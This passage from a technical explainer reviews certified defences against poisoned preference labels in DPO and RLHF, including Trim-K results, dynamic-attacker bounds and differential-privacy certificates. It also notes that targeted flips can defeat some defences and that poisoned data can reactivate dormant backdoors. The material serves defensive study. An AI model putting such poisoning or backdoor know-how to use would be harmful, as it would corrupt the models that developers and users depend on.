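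Suppose an attacker flips ten labels among 1,000 pairs that differ in one feature. If the model is nearly undecided, the formula limits the change in the score gap to 0.12. If gaps can reach 4.6, the limit is 3.0. Under ordinary DPO, the same flips would actually change a gap of zero by 0.04 and a gap of 4.6 by 0.70.

The same argument gives tighter limits for ordinary DPO, 0.04 and 1.0, than for the defence. Without trimming, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, and that sum is one of the terms in the brackets. Trimming therefore always increases the formula's worst-case gradient error. Trim-K can still work better in practice, because discarding honest pairs often adds less error than the formula allows for.

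The guarantee also needs several assumptions:

- The features are fixed, as in a log-linear policy.
- The developer's $K$ is at least the true number of flips.
- Training uses the whole dataset at each step.
- The weights stay within some distance $R$ of the starting model.

At a budget of 30%, the bound adds nothing to the last assumption, which already limits the distance between the two sets of weights to $2R$. The formula gives at least $4.6R$ whatever the features are. If the remaining pairs have large feature differences, some gap in the region can be wide enough to make $c$ tiny. If the differences are small, $\lambda_{\min}$ is tiny.

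### Trim-K against 48,000 flips

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped in three different ways. The table shows each policy's KL divergence from a policy trained on clean data, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt, where lower is better.

| Method | Random flips | Highest scores flipped | Targeted attack |
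|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty on large changes | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with the penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

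Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs it discards. It does worse than no defence against the targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses flips by direction as well as size. Trim-K discarded only 42% of the altered pairs, compared with 30% for random discarding. Flips still made up a quarter of the remaining labels, and Trim-K had also discarded many unaltered ones.

Most of the improvement in the targeted case comes from the penalty. Adding Trim-K reduces the divergence by a further 9%. The scores help, since discarding the same number of pairs at random gave a worse result in all ten trials.

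Defences built for random errors can make a targeted attack more damaging. Robust DPO was the best method against random flips, but under the targeted attack both it and Dr. DPO ended up more than three times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO. WDPO, which other researchers designed for shifts in the data, ended up closest to the clean policy under the targeted attack. But it was also 0.096 away from the clean policy when there was no attack, so it seems to resist attackers partly by responding less to the labels in general.

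Choosing $K$ is awkward too. With no attack and $K$ set to 30%, Trim-K ended up 0.018 from the clean policy and Soft-Trim-K 0.007. In another experiment, the attacker always flipped 20% of the labels while the researchers varied the defender's guess from 0% to 32%. Without the penalty, larger guesses generally made Trim-K worse on all three datasets. When the researchers let held-out pairs choose the budget, Trim-K's choice was to discard nothing in eight of nine runs. (That choice relied on comparison with a clean policy, which a real defender wouldn't have.)

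In a small test with a neural network on top of fixed features, trimming again helped only when combined with the penalty. The proof doesn't extend to such a network, because a flip's effect on the gradient changes as the network learns.

### Attackers who watch the training

All of these guarantees assume that the attacker alters a dataset once. A developer who keeps training on users' ratings faces attackers who can see how the model responds and adjust their next rating. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for this case, assuming that each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability and that the attacker knows everything about the model's current state.

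Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm done when the model has weights $\theta$, and let $h$ be any function of the weights. The long-run average harm is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\;z}\;\Big\{\ell(\theta)+\mathbb E\big[h(\theta')\big]-h(\theta)\Big\},$$

where $z$ is the attacker's next example and $\theta'$ the weights after the next update. Over a long run, the rises and falls in $h$ cancel out, which leaves only the harm. The difficulty is finding an $h$ that gives a small maximum, and Bose and colleagues do this only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.

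In image experiments with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, every attack tried did less harm than the certificate allowed. In a test on ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset that scores single answers for helpfulness and correctness, a poor choice of learning rate and penalty made a linear reward model much more vulnerable.

The test didn't use comparisons, but extending it to them looks easy, because for a linear reward model, choosing between two answers is the same as classifying the difference between their features. Bose and colleagues use a loss that drops to zero for an example once the model gets it right by a clear margin, so honest labels on well-learned pairs no longer affect the weights. Much of what keeps the weights from shifting therefore has to come from their penalty.

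Reinforcement learning from recorded experience has stronger certificates. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, base theirs on differential privacy. They add noise during training so that changing a limited number of examples can't greatly change the probability of any outcome. If $J$ is the expected score after clean training and $b$ the highest possible score, the expected score after poisoning is at least

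$$e^{-\varepsilon}(J-b\,\delta),$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ depend on the noise and on the number of changes. (This $\delta$ has nothing to do with Trim-K's.) With a negligible $\delta$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.69, the model keeps at least half its score.

A defense that adds noise could guarantee that performance on the Atari game Freeway would fall by no more than half with 7.17% of the recorded games poisoned. COPA, an earlier method based on splitting the data, could guarantee this with only 0.008% poisoned. Even without an attack, the noise lowered one algorithm's average Freeway score from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9, and the heaviest noise lowered its average score on the game Breakout from 385 to 268. These guarantees also rely on the game's own numerical score. A guarantee about a reward model's scores would be much less useful, since the attacker may have corrupted that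 model.

### What no certificate covers yet

None of these proofs covers a full language model trained in the usual way on one preference dataset. Splitting the data works for real language models but requires many of them, and the guarantees for a single model hold only if its features are fixed. The proofs also don't cover both stages of RLHF. Bounding the change in the reward model's weights doesn't limit what the language model will learn from the reward model's scores, because the second stage searches for answers that score well and may find the ones where the reward model has changed most.

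The certificates for DPO also assume that the starting model has not been poisoned. If it has, all 20 copies inherit the fault and may give the same harmful answer, which the vote would then certify. Sanderson and colleagues showed that this risk is more than theoretical by using a small amount of poisoned preference data to reactivate a dormant backdoor from fine-tuning.

Backdoors triggered by hidden cues are another gap, and Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors among the threats that remain open. Each of their certificates applies to a single prompt, so a developer who certifies thousands of ordinary prompts learns nothing about a prompt containing an unknown cue. The system could, however, calculate a new certificate for each answer it gives and warn the user when the models disagree.

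A developer can avoid poisoned preference labels by training without preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues point to group relative policy optimization, a method that can score a model's answers with an automatic rule instead. But other researchers have planted backdoors through the training data for such methods, and while an automatic rule can check a sum, it's hard to write one that checks whether a cleaning tip is safe.
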